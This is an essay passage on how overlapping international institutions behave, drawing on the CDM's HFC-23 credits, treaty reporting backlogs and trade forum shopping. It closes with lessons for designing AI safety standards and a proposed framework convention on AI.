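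The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001* (2010) warned that the credits could be worth more than the HCFC-22 itself. The panel, which advised on the scheme's rules, noted that HFC-23 projects had received 52% of all credits issued by then.

#### The limits and how factories responded

Officials had anticipated the problem, so they gave credits only to factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. Each factory could earn credits for HCFC-22 production only up to its highest yearly level in that period. It could count waste only up to its lowest yearly rate in that period or 3%, whichever was lower.

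Factories seem to have treated these limits as targets. The panel found that twelve factories stopped production when they reached their HCFC-22 limit, while two produced less and six produced more. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, waste rates at most factories converged toward 3%. Lower rates were possible, since one factory had averaged 1.1% for five months.

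The panel was cautious about why a factory would stop at its limit, since it might have scheduled its yearly maintenance for then. The panel concluded that critics were right about one case but that not all factories behaved that way.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) provided stronger evidence by comparing periods when factories could claim credits with periods when they could not. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23, a waste gas, when it earned them no credits. Maintenance schedules could explain why a factory stopped production, but not easily why it produced more waste only when the waste earned credits.

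A related Kyoto scheme had similar results in Russia. A later study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste gases at Russian plants increased dramatically after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

The credits also worked against the Montreal Protocol. In 2007, its members agreed to phase out HCFC-22 faster, except as a raw material for other chemicals. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) said that the credits undermined this agreement by encouraging factories to keep making the gas. European governments were meanwhile contributing to a fund that helped developing countries stop making it, so European money supported both its production and its phase-out.

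#### Changing the rules

The CDM's board suspended the crediting rule in 2010. CDM Watch (2011), a campaign group, reported that the proposed revision would lower the limit on waste from 3% to 1% or 1.4%. The board adopted a stricter rule in November 2011. The EIA's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) said the new rule cut the number of credits by two-thirds but still left factories with an incentive to produce more HCFC-22.

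The EU went further and banned these credits from its carbon market starting in 2013, with a short transition for reductions that factories had already made. It did not need the CDM board's agreement because each buyer could decide which credits to accept.

In 2016, 19 years after Kyoto, governments addressed the conflict between the treaties with the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Developed countries must cut their HFC consumption by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80–85% by 2047. Since 2020, or the date of ratification if later, members have also had to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC and HFC production "to the extent practicable", instead of receiving credits for doing so.

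#### What happened to HFC-23 emissions

HFC-23 emissions have not fallen nearly as much as governments' reports suggest. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, note that China reported preventing 45% of its HFC-23 emissions from HCFC-22 production in 2015 and 99.8% in 2018. India ordered its factories to destroy all their HFC-23 from 2016. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that global emissions should have dropped by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but atmospheric measurements showed that they had risen.

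The gap remained after Kigali took effect. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates global emissions of 14,200 tonnes in 2023, while all known sources should have produced only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. Emissions from eastern China alone were about 5,600 tonnes, although China had reported 900 for the whole country. Emissions had fallen by 16% since their peak in 2018–2019, so Kigali may have had some effect.

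The cause of the gap is still uncertain. Factories may be destroying less than governments report, or there may be an unidentified source. Monitoring stations also cannot yet provide estimates for several producing countries, including India and Russia.

The timing suggests that verification matters. From 1995 to 2014, the reported and measured figures agreed closely, and for much of that time factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 only after the destruction was verified. The gap appeared in 2015, when national programs took over. But the payments had also ended by then, so the timing cannot show whether the loss of money or of outside checks caused the gap.

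### Too many reports

In *International Environmental Law* (1993), the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss described another problem with overlap, which she called "treaty congestion". By then there were almost 900 international legal instruments that dealt at least partly with the environment. New agreements often brought their own meetings, secretariats and reports, and countries with few officials struggled to keep up.

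States have fallen far behind on the reports they owe under the UN's human rights treaties. Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, reported in *Strengthening the United Nations Human Rights Treaty Body System* (2012) that a state that had joined all the main treaties owed about 20 reports every ten years. Only 16% of the reports due in 2010 and 2011 arrived on time, and 626 reports were overdue in April 2012.

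These figures fit Brown Weiss's warning, but they don't show that the number of treaties caused the delays. A government may also report late because it has something to hide or because nobody punishes late reporting. A better test would be whether a government takes longer to report on its existing treaties after it joins another one.

The committees that review the reports were also short of time. They already had a backlog of more than 250 reports, which would have been longer if every state had reported on time. In 2014, the General Assembly gave the committees more meeting time, limited the length of reports and encouraged a simpler procedure in which states answer a list of questions.

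### Do more institutions help?

Judith Kelley's *The More the Merrier?* (2009) examines elections that several international organizations observe at once. Kelley found that when observers agree, each makes the others' verdict more credible, and that one organization can sometimes criticize a government that another is reluctant to offend. She also found that when observers disagree, a government can cite the most favorable verdict. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, for example, Commonwealth observers criticized the vote while those from the Organization of African Unity endorsed it.

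Laura Gómez-Mera's *Regime Complexity and Global Governance* (2016) takes a more favorable view of overlap in the fight against human trafficking. A UN protocol from 2000 requires its members to make trafficking a crime, but for many years had no system for reviewing compliance. Other institutions did some of the reviewing. Experts from the Council of Europe visit its members, and the US State Department grades governments every year.

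Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *Politics by Number* (2015) that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the United States had included them in its reports. This suggests that overlap can help when a new institution adds scrutiny that the older one lacks. But the United States can also restrict aid to countries with the lowest grade, so its power may explain the result better than the number of institutions does.

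Marc Busch's *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007) examines how governments choose where to bring a trade complaint when they have more than one option. Members of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) could use either its panels or the World Trade Organization (WTO). Busch argued that a government considers both where it is most likely to win and which ruling will be most useful later. A WTO ruling can help it in later disputes with many other countries, but those countries can also use the ruling against it.

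Busch illustrated this with two disputes. Mexico used NAFTA to challenge American restrictions on its brooms, while the United States went to the WTO over Canada's treatment of foreign magazines. These examples show how the reasoning works, but two cases are too few to show how often governments follow it.

### What carries over to AI

The HFC-23 case shows the risk of rewarding companies for improvement when they control the starting point. No AI safety standard currently pays developers for reducing risk. But if a regulator lowered fines according to how many dangerous behaviors a developer removed from a model before release, the developer could earn a larger reduction by starting with a worse model. A fixed requirement for the finished model would avoid this. Schneider similarly proposed a strict benchmark for HFC-23 that did not depend on each factory's own waste.

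The case also shows the value of measurements that do not depend on the regulated companies. Scientists found the missing HFC-23 by sampling the air, but a regulator cannot detect a skipped safety test this way. Monitoring computing power may be the closest substitute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the argument that computing power is easier to monitor than other inputs because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. Monitoring chips could reveal a large training run, but not whether the developer had tested the model properly.

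The numerical estimates from the pollution studies do not apply to AI standards. Slechten and Verardi had data on 150 countries over 38 years, while METR's list of companies with safety promises has only 20 names and covers a few years. Acid rain treaties also reduced carbon dioxide because the same fuels produce both pollutants. A shared safety test may help a developer meet two AI standards, but the pollution studies don't show how large that effect would be.

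AI laws also bind companies directly, so companies have less freedom to choose which rules apply to them. The United Kingdom could stay out of the Helsinki Protocol, but a large frontier developer cannot opt out of SB 53, though it can refuse a voluntary code, as Meta did, or sign only one chapter, as xAI did. Developers cannot choose their regulator the way governments choose a trade tribunal, because California and the EU can each act on the same incident.

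The closest parallel to the human rights committees' backlog is the position of AI regulators, who have to read what every company sends them.

### A framework convention on AI

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is already called a framework convention, but Villalobos and Maas consider it too limited for the risks of advanced AI. It exempts national security, defense and work on AI systems before deployment, and most of its duties repeat existing international rules. States outside the group that negotiated it can join only if all the members agree.

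They propose a separate convention open to all states. It would be a hybrid, with specific duties where governments already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste used this approach, with detailed rules on transporting waste and a later protocol on liability. Their AI convention would also:

- prohibit certain dangerous kinds of AI from the start;
- give an international institution the power to verify compliance immediately;
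- list the protocols that members must negotiate, possibly with deadlines;
- make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance.

The history of HFC-23 supports the proposal for early verification. A duty to destroy the gas did not ensure that governments' reports matched what scientists measured. A convention that left verification to a later protocol could have the same problem for years, and states with the most to hide could decline to join that protocol.

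The list of protocols would do less to stop countries from choosing which protocols to join. A convention can require its members to negotiate a protocol by a set date, but they can still refuse to ratify the result. The United Kingdom and Poland were among the largest sulfur emitters in the air-pollution convention, and neither joined the Helsinki Protocol. A protocol on frontier models without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading developers.

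Economic incentives could make refusal more costly. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in the gases it controlled, and it took effect much faster than the other protocols in the table. It also helped that only a few companies made most of these gases and that substitutes were becoming available. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute that would let them give up their most powerful models at little cost.

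Governments would also have to agree on which models to cover. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments would have to update any threshold regularly as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a treaty that requires audits above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development.

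Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on gases it already covers through an "adjustment", as they did for HCFCs in 2007, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new group of gases requires an amendment, such as the one agreed in Kigali, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI convention could let its members adjust a computing threshold in the same way, but governments would have to accept in advance that they might be bound by a change they had voted against.
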